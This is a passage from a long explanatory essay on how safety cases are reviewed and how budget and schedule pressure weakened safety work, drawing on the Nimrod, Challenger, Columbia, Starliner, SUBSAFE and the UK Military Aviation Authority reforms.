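In the Cambrian project, the assessor examined the safety case documents and Network Rail's panel decided whether to accept them. A third organisation, the Notified Body, checked the system against European rules for compatible signalling. GEST's specifications never stated that the screen needed its own separate source of data, and none of the three caught the omission. The Notified Body didn't have to examine GEST in detail, and the assessor's remit didn't include a critical assessment of the specifications. Network Rail did have to review them, but RAIB thought it probably lacked the experience to do this rigorously.

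RAIB was not entirely consistent about the assessor. Its summary says the assessor had to review the design documentation and failed to spot the gap, which makes the assessor look more at fault than RAIB's description of the assessor's remit does.

In defence, independent assessment is partly optional. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) guidance *SMP02. Safety Committee* (2024) describes a committee that reviews each project's safety case and advises the official responsible for safety, who makes the decision. The committee can include an Independent Safety Auditor, "if appointed". The standard quorum includes the design organisation and the author of the safety case report but not the auditor, although a project can add them. MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also asks for independent review only "where necessary". Following a recommendation made after the troubled Ajax armoured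 vehicle programme, committees must record challenges to the safety argument and their response, which should help if someone raises those challenges.

Nuclear operators do much of this work in-house. The standard site licence requires an operator to arrange for its safety cases to be written and assessed, and to consult a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can also examine a case itself. In-house assessors have better access to the plant than outside assessors, but they have the same employer as the people who wrote the case.

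### Why assessors miss things

The obvious worry is that an assessor paid by the client may have a financial reason not to object. Suppose an assessor expects to earn £500,000 from a client over the next ten years, and thinks that raising a serious objection has a 1 in 10 chance of ending the relationship. Objecting then has an expected cost of £50,000. If the flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost the assessor £20 million, staying silent has an expected cost of £20,000, so an assessor who cared only about money would stay silent.

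Most assessors presumably care about more than money, and RAIB's lessons from the Cambrian case concerned scope and misplaced trust, not fees. Having the buyer, rather than the safety case's author, pay the assessor helps only if the buyer wants to hear bad news. QinetiQ's customer on the Nimrod was the Ministry's project team, which also wanted the safety case finished.

Unclear terms of reference do more certain damage, because an assessor can do everything in its contract and still leave the dangerous part unexamined. RAIB told assessors to find out how thorough other people's reviews were before relying on them. It also recommended that Network Rail define what independent assessors should do. According to RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2023), the rail regulator has reported that Network Rail says it has completed this work. That claim seems to rest on Network Rail's word.

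Assessors also depend on authors for information. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, notes that authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. Reviewers may then have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, usually by hand. Even reviewers with plenty of time may lack the information they need. Six people spent about four person-months on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), but they had no system model or hazard analysis to check because Google DeepMind had published neither.

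Objections are harder to resolve when the review comes late. Engineers can add a missing sentence to a specification in an hour while they are still designing the software, but fixing the same omission once trains depend on the software may mean closing the line. Early involvement isn't enough, however, since Network Rail gave its assessor documents from the early stages of the project.

Even a well-timed review is worthless if nobody reads the reports, as happened when QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case. A customer can make it harder to sign off unread reports, and much easier to notice when it happens, by requiring assessors to list the claims they tested, the evidence they used and the parts they didn't examine. For GEST, such a list might have shown Network Rail that nobody was examining the specifications.

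### How many flaws do reviewers catch?

Review is one of the most common ways to gain confidence in a safety case, according to the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. But no published study seems to measure what share of the flaws paid assessors find. We can't work it out from accident reports, because they describe the flaws assessors missed and seldom mention the ones assessors caught.

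The fallacy study by Greenwell and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what its two reviewers missed in the first safety case, where they marked 15 and 18 fallacies with only four in common. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 15, or about 27 per cent. If that reviewer was equally good at finding all the others, the 18 fallacies were also about 27 per cent of the total:

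15 × 18 ÷ 4 ≈ 68

The two reviewers found 29 between them, so they would have missed about 39.

One reviewer stopped marking the repeated mistake, which reduced the overlap between the reviewers' findings and makes the estimate too high. But both reviewers will tend to find the fallacies that are easiest to see, which makes the estimate too low. The reviewers were also researchers looking for bad reasoning, not assessors looking for hazards.

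A buyer could test its assessors by planting flaws in a copy of a safety case. Suppose an assessor found 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, and also found 9 real ones. If the planted flaws were as hard to spot as the real ones, those 9 would be about 60% of the real flaws, so there would be about 15 in total, with about 6 still to find.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that this wouldn't delay the submarine. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which implies more than 400 substandard joints on board. The Navy thinks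 at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that submarines keep water out and can surface if it gets in. A programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence that a submarine is fit to sail. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, and a separate safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop certification until its concern is resolved.

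The Navy also requires what it calls *objective quality evidence*, such as a signed welding record or the results of a pressure test. It will not certify work without this evidence, however well the work was done. An engineer's opinion that a joint is probably sound does not count. Auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records. Many designers and senior managers routinely sail on the sea trials, so they share some of the crew's personal interest in whether the vessel is safe.

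The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost one more, *Scorpion*, in 1968. (Leveson, in testimony on offshore drilling published by MIT, praises SUBSAFE but wrongly states that no American submarine had been lost since the programme began.) *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme wouldn't have prevented its loss. With one loss in 40 years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the loss rate is 4.7 ÷ 40 a year, or about one loss every eight and a half years, so the rate almost certainly fell.

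It is harder to know how much of this was due to SUBSAFE. A nuclear submarine of the 1990s had little in common with one built in 1915, and the Navy changed its designs, training and operations as well as its certification. Leaving a submarine such as *Scorpion* out of the loss record because it lacked certification can also make a programme look better than the fleet's experience warrants.

The programme's record in the 1980s is perhaps better evidence that separate challenge works. A newly independent safety office found discrepancies in its audits, and a senior review group then found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy found these problems without first losing a certified submarine, although this is the Navy's own account.

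SUBSAFE also has a much narrower scope than most safety cases. It covers flooding and recovery, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Much of its evidence shows that workers built the submarine to the standard, which is useful only if the standard is right. The Nimrod's design put fuel couplings near a hot duct, so perfect records would have confirmed only that the couplings were where the drawings put them.

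### In-house, or by the designers?

Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator or the armed services, instead of industry, should write and maintain military safety cases, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. He had good reasons. Outsourcing had allowed the Ministry to stop thinking about its own aircraft, and people who help write a safety case are more likely to use it.

But the designers know things that nobody else does, such as which loads they assumed and which failures they ruled out. They can also change the design while changes are still cheap. Leveson argued in her testimony that companies should have the main responsibility for safety, with regulators overseeing them, because companies have more direct control over what happens. The MOD's guidance on safety committees similarly warns that if officials try to control the detailed design, the Ministry will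 take responsibility away from the designer. Haddon-Cave's proposal is also awkward because, if the regulator writes the safety case, somebody else has to examine it.

His argument is strongest on ownership. The operator should own and understand the safety case, but it doesn't have to write every page. The MOD's 2024 guidance combines information from contractors and the Ministry, which seems better for a new system. For an old aircraft, where the main uncertainties are its condition and how crews use it, the operator should write much more of the case.

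For the petrol tank, the builder would write the argument about the alarm and state the highest pumping rate it covers. The pipeline company's operators would supply the actual rate and the drill times, and the company would assemble the full argument and sign it. Before buying the pumps, the company would appoint an assessor with the right to inspect the site and question anyone. The assessor would report to the directors rather than to the manager who wants the pumps running.

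This only works if the company employs people who can follow the argument, and such people are hard to keep. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had a net gain of 300, and that he still worried about having enough to oversee submarine work properly.

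## How did budget and schedule pressure turn warnings into accepted risks?

The Ministry of Defence was also losing experienced engineers in the years before the Nimrod accident, while it tried to save money. In July 1998 a team from the RAF's flight safety inspectorate finished a review of the Nimrod fleet. The team found low staffing, declining experience and poor morale, and warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. It thought the aircraft would stay safe only if managers paid close attention. At a meeting that September, people dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

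Haddon-Cave recounts this in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* and calls the warning prescient. When he visited the Nimrods' base ten years later, ordinary staff told him much the same things. The passages he quotes are about workload, and they were a good reason not to give the same people more to do. They are not about hot ducts or fuel couplings, so nobody could have fixed the fatal hazard just by reading them.

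### Twenty per cent in five years

In 1998 the government also published its Strategic Defence Review, which led the Ministry to merge the three services' support organisations into one Defence Logistics Organisation in April 2000. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting its output costs (the cost of the support it provided) by 20 per cent within about five years. This was on top of a 3 per cent cut in the defence budget over three years and an assumed efficiency saving of 3 per cent a year for four years.

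Cowan told the inquiry that he had chosen the figure himself, and that it could have been 15 or 25 per cent. He hadn't assessed the risks of the programme as a whole, because he expected people to assess each saving separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this defence. By mid-2002 the organisation had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Someone assessing one of them might correctly find that it took little of an engineer's time, without noticing that the same engineer was working on a dozen others. From April 2000, British nuclear operators had to assess how reorganisations would affect safety, but the armed forces had no similar rule until 2006.

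The Ministry took the expected savings out of budgets at the start of each year, so a team that missed its savings target ran short of money. One former team leader told Haddon-Cave that exceeding one's budget was "a heinous crime".

When Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger succeeded Cowan in September 2002, the organisation had saved only 5.6 per cent towards its 20 per cent target. It had been saving a little over 2 percentage points a year and would now need to save about 4. British forces were already in Afghanistan, and the invasion of Iraq was six months away. Pledger admitted that he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but he felt he had been given a job and had to do it. He sped the programme up. The organisation's business plan for 2003 listed 12 main risks, none of which concerned safety.

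### From savings to weaker safety work

Haddon-Cave lists ten changes that weakened the Ministry's oversight of its aircraft. Half of them show how the damage happened.

| Change | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|
| The Ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF in 2000 | Senior officers no longer had to defend the safety of each aircraft type in front of him |
| It carried out fewer full airworthiness audits between 2000 and 2005 | The remaining audits mostly checked procedures |
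| It absorbed the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a joint body in 2002 | The new body couldn't audit below headquarters level |
| It merged technical support for land, sea and air in 2004 | Project teams became less able to analyse defect records, including the Nimrod's |
| It removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness in 2005 | The Nimrod team leader answered directly to a much more senior officer, who had little time for any one aircraft |

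The Nimrod safety case was finished by early 2005, so the last change can't explain its faults, and the 2004 merger can explain few of them. The merger better explains why the Ministry failed to notice that fuel leaks were becoming more common.

The effect on the safety case is easier to trace through individuals. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, received a letter in 2003 setting out his responsibilities. It heavily emphasised the savings programme, and airworthiness came up only in the last of its 31 paragraphs. Michael Eagles, who was in charge of the aircraft within the team, was busy negotiating support contracts. Neither had much time left for the safety case. Between 2002 and 2005 Baber reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could easily tell whether an engineer was neglecting something.

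Sometimes the link between money and safety was more direct. In the logistics organisation's safety report for 2003, officials acknowledged that teams couldn't afford some modifications that would have improved airworthiness. The same officials stated that the airworthiness of aircraft "has not been compromised".

### Challenger and the O-rings

NASA made a similar mistake with a much more specific warning. On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the loss to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each of the joints between segments with two rubber O-rings. Hot gas got past both rings and burned through the joint.

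The design didn't allow for hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and they found it again on later flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, and the damage seemed less alarming. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to the way NASA justified flying with this damage. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth that would make it fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge hasn't fallen down, but the beam wasn't supposed to crack, so engineers can't claim to know how much margin is left.

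In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. This can happen even when people study the sign closely. NASA and Thiokol measured the erosion, discussed it and reported on it, but they changed their standard to fit the results, from expecting no erosion to accepting any amount close to what they had seen before. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joints, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

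NASA also planned to increase its flights to 24 a year, but managed only nine in 1985. The commission found that this schedule had strained the whole programme.

The evening before the launch, unusually cold weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, the lowest for any previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They came back to the call and approved the launch.

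The engineers couldn't say at what temperature the rings would fail. In an ordinary launch review, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait, because the contractor had to show that its booster was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that at this meeting they instead had to prove the launch was unsafe. This *inverted burden of proof* matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whichever side has to prove its case then loses.

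### Sixteen flights without damage

The evidence was stronger than it looked that evening. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven sets had damage in the joints between segments. The people discussing temperature compared only those seven flights. Four had launched below 65°F and three at 70°F or above, including one at 75°F, so the damage seemed unrelated to temperature.

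Including the flights without damage gives a very different picture.

| Temperature of the joints | Damaged | Undamaged | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This exaggerates the evidence a little, because the dividing line at 65°F comes from looking at the data first. Even so, it should have worried anyone who was about to launch in much colder weather.

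With Challenger, people made the cold look harmless by leaving out the undamaged flights, which didn't seem relevant to a discussion of damage. Without those flights, nobody could see how much more often damage happened in the cold. In the earlier example of a system with ten reported test passes, the author left out failures instead, which made the system look safe.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data from all 23 flights to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, and estimated that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

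The 13 per cent is a rough figure, because no shuttle had launched within 20 degrees of that temperature and the statisticians had to extend their curve well beyond the data. They also had years for the analysis, while the engineers had an evening. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) argued in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers didn't have all the temperatures they would have needed. If so, the fault lay less in how the engineers presented their data than in a rule that allowed the launch to go ahead without the missing temperatures.

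### Columbia and the foam

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front of the left wing, which let in hot gas as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

NASA's design requirements didn't allow foam to hit the shuttle either. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents between flights, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem that took up time on the ground. In October 2002 a large piece fell from the same part of the tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with it formally. Another shuttle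 flew the next month, and Columbia was the next to launch.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the foam strike wanted the military to photograph the wing. The Board counted three separate requests for images, and managers turned down or failed to pursue all of them. The managers already believed that foam couldn't endanger the shuttle, so they saw no need for pictures, but without pictures the engineers couldn't show that the wing was damaged. The Board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe.

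According to the Board, the shuttle programme had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA had also promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Columbia wasn't going to the station, but if managers had treated the foam loss in October as a serious anomaly, they might have had to delay flights to it. The Board thought the deadline had begun to influence their decisions, and that they worried more about the foam's effect on the schedule than about the damage to the wing.

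Haddon-Cave compared Columbia with the Nimrod in detail. Human Factors 101 lists the causes the two had in common, including staff cuts, constant reorganisation, outsourcing and uncertainty about when the craft would retire. An expensive repair is hard to justify on an aircraft due to be scrapped in two years, even if its retirement has already been postponed twice. Haddon-Cave was already discussing the parallels with Columbia during his inquiry, so the list doesn't independently confirm the Board's findings.

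### Did it happen again with Starliner?

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid two companies to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it could use one if the other was grounded. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule didn't carry one until June 2024. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four, and it docked. NASA published its investigation in February 2026.

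There had been plenty of warning about the thrusters. Some had failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew, and ground tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then approved the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. These decisions fit Vaughan's definition well.

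The burden of proof also seems to have shifted. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show that it was safe. One said that arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill".

For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the launch was scheduled to be less than six months away. The investigators quoted by SpaceQ (2026) found that this restricted work to reduce risk. A team that expects to launch in six months won't start a redesign that takes a year, even if the launch later slips by three years. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two providers had also influenced engineering decisions.

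In this case, though, NASA eventually listened to the doubters. It brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent, another thruster failed and left one axis of control with no backup, so one more failure there would have killed anyone on board.

NASA has classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the loss of the two shuttles. But SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman didn't mean to equate them. The category covers any mishap costing more than $2 million, and this one cost about $200 million. The findings about NASA's culture come largely from 66 interviews, and Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took office in December 2025. Still, the record of thruster failures doesn't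 depend on anyone's memory. The pattern recurred before the launch, but it was weaker in the decision about how to bring the crew home.

### Is pressure a root cause?

Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganisation were a significant cause of the loss of XV230. One objection is that most organisations under pressure don't have a disaster. All of the Ministry's project teams, about 100 in total and roughly 25 of them responsible for aircraft, had to help meet the savings target. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the loss of Challenger and Columbia's last flight.

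Pressure could be very harmful even if most organisations under it avoid a major accident. Suppose an organisation has a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year, and pressure doubles it. After ten years, 82 per cent of the organisations under pressure would still have had no accident, compared with 90 per cent of the others. A researcher would need about 240 organisations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, so a few accident reports can't prove that pressure is harmful.

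The Nimrod's dangerous combination of duct, conditioning pack and refuelling equipment was complete by about 1989. Haddon-Cave describes the mid-1990s as something like a golden age for RAF airworthiness, when the chief engineer questioned senior officers so closely that one who came unprepared could expect to be "skinned alive". Yet those reviews didn't remove the hazard. The cuts therefore can't explain why nobody dealt with it in its first ten years. At most, they explain why the Ministry wasted the opportunity that the safety case gave it from 2001.

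Even that explanation is incomplete. BAE Systems and QinetiQ also did poor work on the safety case, although the 20 per cent goal wasn't theirs. More supervision might not have helped, since auditors in 2004 and 2005 praised the Nimrod team's safety management, including how it handled its hazard log. Haddon-Cave accepted that it was difficult to identify the effect of any one of his ten changes, though he had no doubt about their combined effect.

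Vaughan found that the managers who approved Challenger's launch had followed their own procedures and believed that the joint was an acceptable risk, as most of the engineers had for years. They hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a looser schedule in January 1986 might have saved that crew by letting NASA wait for warmer weather, but NASA would have kept flying with the same joint.

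Calling pressure the root cause therefore claims too much. Pressure makes a warning harder to take seriously, and people who already half believe a system is safe need less persuading to carry on. This effect is still serious, and no organisation can avoid it entirely, because all have budgets and deadlines.

An organisation can decide what will stop a launch or a flight before anyone is waiting for the answer, but this helps less if the person responsible for the schedule can waive the decision. NASA had a formal constraint on the shuttle's booster joints. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who imposed it, also waived it before each flight, and he was responsible for getting the boosters ready on time. Under the US Navy's SUBSAFE rules, he would have had to ask a separate technical authority for each waiver.

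## What changed after the Nimrod review, and did it work?

Haddon-Cave wanted a similar separation for British military aircraft, with a regulator that neither bought nor flew them. He based his 84 recommendations on four principles, which Aerossurance quotes: leadership, independence, people ("not just Process and Paper") and simplicity. In December 2009 the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 and rejected the rest, according to slides by Toy (2014), a commodore at the new regulator. The ministry agreed only in principle to write safety cases in-house and to let the regulator own them.

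### A regulator and named duty holders

The Ministry of Defence (2009) announced the two main reforms together. The first was the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work on 1 April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying and audits those who must follow them. Its first head was a three-star officer, an air marshal, as Haddon-Cave had recommended.

The second reform made named people accountable for the risk to life from flying. The three levels of duty holder are the head of the service, a senior commander responsible for a group of aircraft, and the commander of the base. Haddon-Cave also wanted their letters of authority to list airworthiness as a separate responsibility and state that whoever delegated it remained responsible too. George Baber's 2003 letter did not mention airworthiness until the last of its 31 paragraphs.

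Other recommendations changed more as they were put into practice. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 review by outside inspectors, lists each recommendation alongside the Ministry's response.

| Haddon-Cave's recommendation | The Ministry's version |
|---|---|
| The regulator owns each aircraft's safety case | The duty holder owns it, and the regulator audits it |
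| The regulator or the services write it, not industry | Industry still supplies the initial design safety case |
| The regulator has ring-fenced money and staff | The regulator bids for its budget in the usual planning process |
| The regulator works on a site away from the people who buy and fly aircraft | Most of its staff work at Abbey Wood in Bristol, the headquarters of the Ministry's equipment organisation |
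| Officers' terms of appointment no longer include "change objectives" | Officers can still have them, but the Ministry reminds them to consider safety |

The first change was an improvement, because a regulator that owned the safety cases would have been auditing its own work. The funding decision is harder to defend. Haddon-Cave had just shown how budget cuts weakened the Ministry's safety work, yet the Ministry left the new regulator subject to the same budget process. As of 2012, the regulator had never been fully staffed.

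### Why "Risk Case" never caught on

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but with a single case for each type of aircraft, maintained throughout its life. Each case was to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED). The "accessible" requirement, for instance, would have ruled out keeping the only full copy on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

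He also wanted to call these documents "Risk Cases", to remind people that they were for managing risk and shouldn't assume safety. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave agreed with McDermid and Kelly that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". A safety case for the petrol tank might conclude that the tank will not overflow, whereas a Risk Case would describe how it could overflow, what prevents this and what still needs fixing. An engineer who found a problem with the pumps would then have an obvious place to record it.

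The Ministry rejected the name "risk case" at the outset. It argued that people across defence and civil industry already understood "safety case", and that a second term would confuse them. This was reasonable, since many suppliers work in both. But in its response to another recommendation, the Ministry promised to issue rules on "platform risk cases", which may make its argument less convincing.

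The definition probably mattered more than the name. Haddon-Cave proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The Ministry accepted this definition for aircraft, and in 2012 the regulator expected it to appear in the next issue of the relevant defence standard. But the Military Aviation Authority's manual still defines a safety case as a structured argument supported by evidence, and cites that same standard.

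This was probably for the best. Haddon-Cave's definition is short and easy to understand, but it doesn't mention an argument, and safety cases written after his Review often lacked one.

### Complete on paper

The 2012 panel marked many recommendations as completed, often because a regulation now existed. For example, it counted the recommendation for a single, concise safety case for each aircraft as complete because the requirements were "contained in regulations". It did not examine in detail whether the safety cases had become shorter or more consistent.

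Haddon-Cave had complained about this kind of audit. But the new rules on safety cases were less than a year old, and the panel agreed with the regulator that people would need time to adjust. The panel also found that maintainers and operators were becoming more involved in safety cases. In 2014 a second panel was satisfied that the Ministry had implemented the recommendations as intended.

The regulator's own audits were less reassuring. They found that safety cases were too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting it, and that people didn't understand how to develop a good safety case, especially while the Ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The problems then emerged late, and commanders had to restrict what the aircraft could do.

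The regulator hired Niteworks, a partnership of the Ministry, industry and universities, to find out why. In October 2016 Niteworks reported that many safety cases separated the risks from equipment from those that came from training, maintenance or the way crews used the aircraft. People called the equipment assessment the "equipment safety case" and confused it with the full safety case. An assessment of the equipment alone could not have shown that Nimrod crews routinely flew with the duct hot. Ten years after the loss of XV230, the Ministry was therefore still writing safety cases that could leave out the same kind of danger.

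The manual doesn't give the number of safety cases the auditors or Niteworks examined, so "all too often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. But the finding is credible because it embarrassed the organisation that published it.

### What the new rules require

The regulator accepted the Niteworks recommendations and used them in Regulatory Article 1205 and the manual that explains it. A safety case now begins before the Ministry has chosen an aircraft.

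| Stage | Who owns the case | What the owner must show |
|---|---|---|
| Outline business case | The official responsible for the purchase | The Ministry could manage the aircraft safely throughout its life |
| Full business case | The same official | Safety influenced the choice of design |
| Test flying | The duty holder for the tests | The test flights are safe enough |
| Service | The duty holder for operations | Everyday flying is safe enough |

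The regulator reviews a report at each stage. It also gives an opinion on the safety case when the project team requests funding, early enough for an objection to change the design. The manual provides questions for reviewers but no template, because one would let people fill in boxes without thinking.

These rules would have helped more with a new Nimrod than with XV230, which had been flying for 33 years when the Ministry made safety cases compulsory for old aircraft. By then it had already passed every stage at which the regulator now formally endorses a case. For an aircraft like that, much depends on routine audits and the duty holder's annual report.

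The owner also decides who provides the independent check. It can be an outside adviser or a safety team from another part of the armed forces, as long as they aren't under undue pressure from commercial interests, colleagues or rank. The Nimrod project team chose its own adviser too. The regulator will now ask for evidence that somebody did the check, but a signature from someone who hadn't read the reports might still be enough.

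### What outsiders found in 2017

In June 2017 nine inspectors spent five days examining the regulator. They came from bodies including Britain's civil aviation and hospital regulators and the French and German military aviation authorities. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) concluded that the regulator was "largely effective". The people it regulates said they couldn't operate properly without it and that the duty holder system added real value.

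Most of this evidence is opinion, and much of it came from people whom the regulator can audit, though they still criticised the regulator freely. Some worried that units were relying on it to catch their mistakes. The panel wanted more emphasis on safety outcomes and less on "serving the processes themselves", and suggested that the regulator consider unannounced audits.

The panel was most critical of how the regulator used information. Military flying generated about 13,000 safety reports a year, and the regulator didn't have enough staff to look for patterns in them. Its two main databases were not linked electronically. Staff had known for about six months about problems with two aircraft, the Sentry and the Tutor, but the regulator's own database showed no problems with either when the inspectors checked. The Ministry had missed the rise in Nimrod fuel leaks for much the same reason.

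By then the regulator had also become part of the Defence Safety Authority, which includes the regulators for land vehicles, ships and nuclear work. Everyone outside the regulator whom the panel asked worried that this would reduce its attention to flying. The regulator's most senior posts were now two-star, one rank below what Haddon-Cave had recommended.

### The Sentry: a fire hazard found on the ground

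In November 2016 the RAF stopped flying all six of its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious faults in the wiring and cabin air systems. Aerossurance cites reports that wiring under the floor had been arcing, which could have started a fire, and that the fire blankets weren't fireproof. At a seminar the following year, engineers discussed the Sentry's continued use of a type of insulation covering that had helped spread a fatal fire on a Swissair airliner in 1998.

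The RAF responded much better than it had to the ruptured duct on the Nimrod XV227 in 2004. This time it grounded the fleet before anyone died. But by then the regulator had existed for more than six years, and the danger of the insulation had been public knowledge for 18. An inspection found the faults, although a good safety case should already have covered what could burn under the floor. The 2012 panel had noted that work on ageing aircraft concentrated more on structures than on systems, which include wiring.

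### The Hawk and Ajax

On 8 November 2011 an ejection seat fired in a Hawk jet of the Red Arrows, the RAF's display team, while the jet was on the ground. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, died because his parachute didn't open. The seat's firing handle had been in an unsafe position even though its safety pin was in place, and an overtightened bolt jammed the parachute mechanism. In 2018 a court fined the manufacturer, Martin-Baker, £1.1 million after it pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence for failing to warn the RAF about overtightening the bolt.

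The Hawk, under the same rule as the Nimrod, had to have a safety case. The accident is a better test of the idea that safety cases should be home-grown than of the new regulations, which were only a few months old. The RAF's own people handled the seats every day and were well placed to discover that the pin could go in while the handle was unsafe. They had much less chance of challenging an assumption about the bolt, because even a home-grown safety case depends on suppliers to report problems, and the manufacturer hadn't passed on what it knew.

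Ajax is an armoured vehicle that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The Ministry had to stop trials after the vehicle's noise and vibration injured soldiers. A review the Ministry published in December 2021 found that people had raised concerns earlier without an adequate response, and that the Ministry didn't give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. In November 2025 the Army again stopped using Ajax after about 30 soldiers became ill on an exercise. A minister had declared the first vehicles ready for operations only weeks earlier.

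The Ministry requires safety cases for land vehicles as well as aircraft. The crews in the Ajax trials could feel the vibration, so the danger was noticed, unlike the Nimrod's. Their objections didn't reach, or didn't persuade, the people who could stop the trials, so the Ministry's safety committees now have to record such challenges.

Ajax suggests that the Ministry didn't apply the lessons of the aviation reforms widely enough, even after it had put its land and aviation regulators into one organisation. It doesn't show that the reforms themselves failed, because the MAA has no authority over armoured vehicles.

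### Is military flying safer?

Accident figures can't show whether the reforms worked, because fatal accidents are rare and the armed forces now have fewer aircraft and fly them less. Suppose they had lost ten aircraft in the decade before the reforms and six in the decade after. Even if the risk hadn't changed, there would be a 23 per cent chance that six or fewer of the 16 losses would fall in the second decade. And if flying hours had dropped by 40 per cent, the loss rate per hour would be the same in both decades.

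In his 2013 speech to the offshore industry, Haddon-Cave said that the regulator was "well on the way to building a world-class organization". He had recommended the regulator himself, so his praise is not independent, but the reforms did fix some of what he had criticised. A named commander now answers for each aircraft's safety, and a regulator outside that commander's chain of command can inspect the work. It is much less clear that the safety cases themselves are better.

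The regulator could find out fairly cheaply. It could pick ten current safety cases, choose 20 factual claims from each, and send someone to check them by inspecting the aircraft and asking the people who fly them. This check would have caught the Nimrod safety case's false claim about fire suppression.

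## What went wrong when Boeing assessed the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf?

Britain's military aviation regulator examines safety cases that other people write. For the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own staff approve much of the aircraft, an arrangement called delegated certification. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and by March 2019 two 737 MAXs had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

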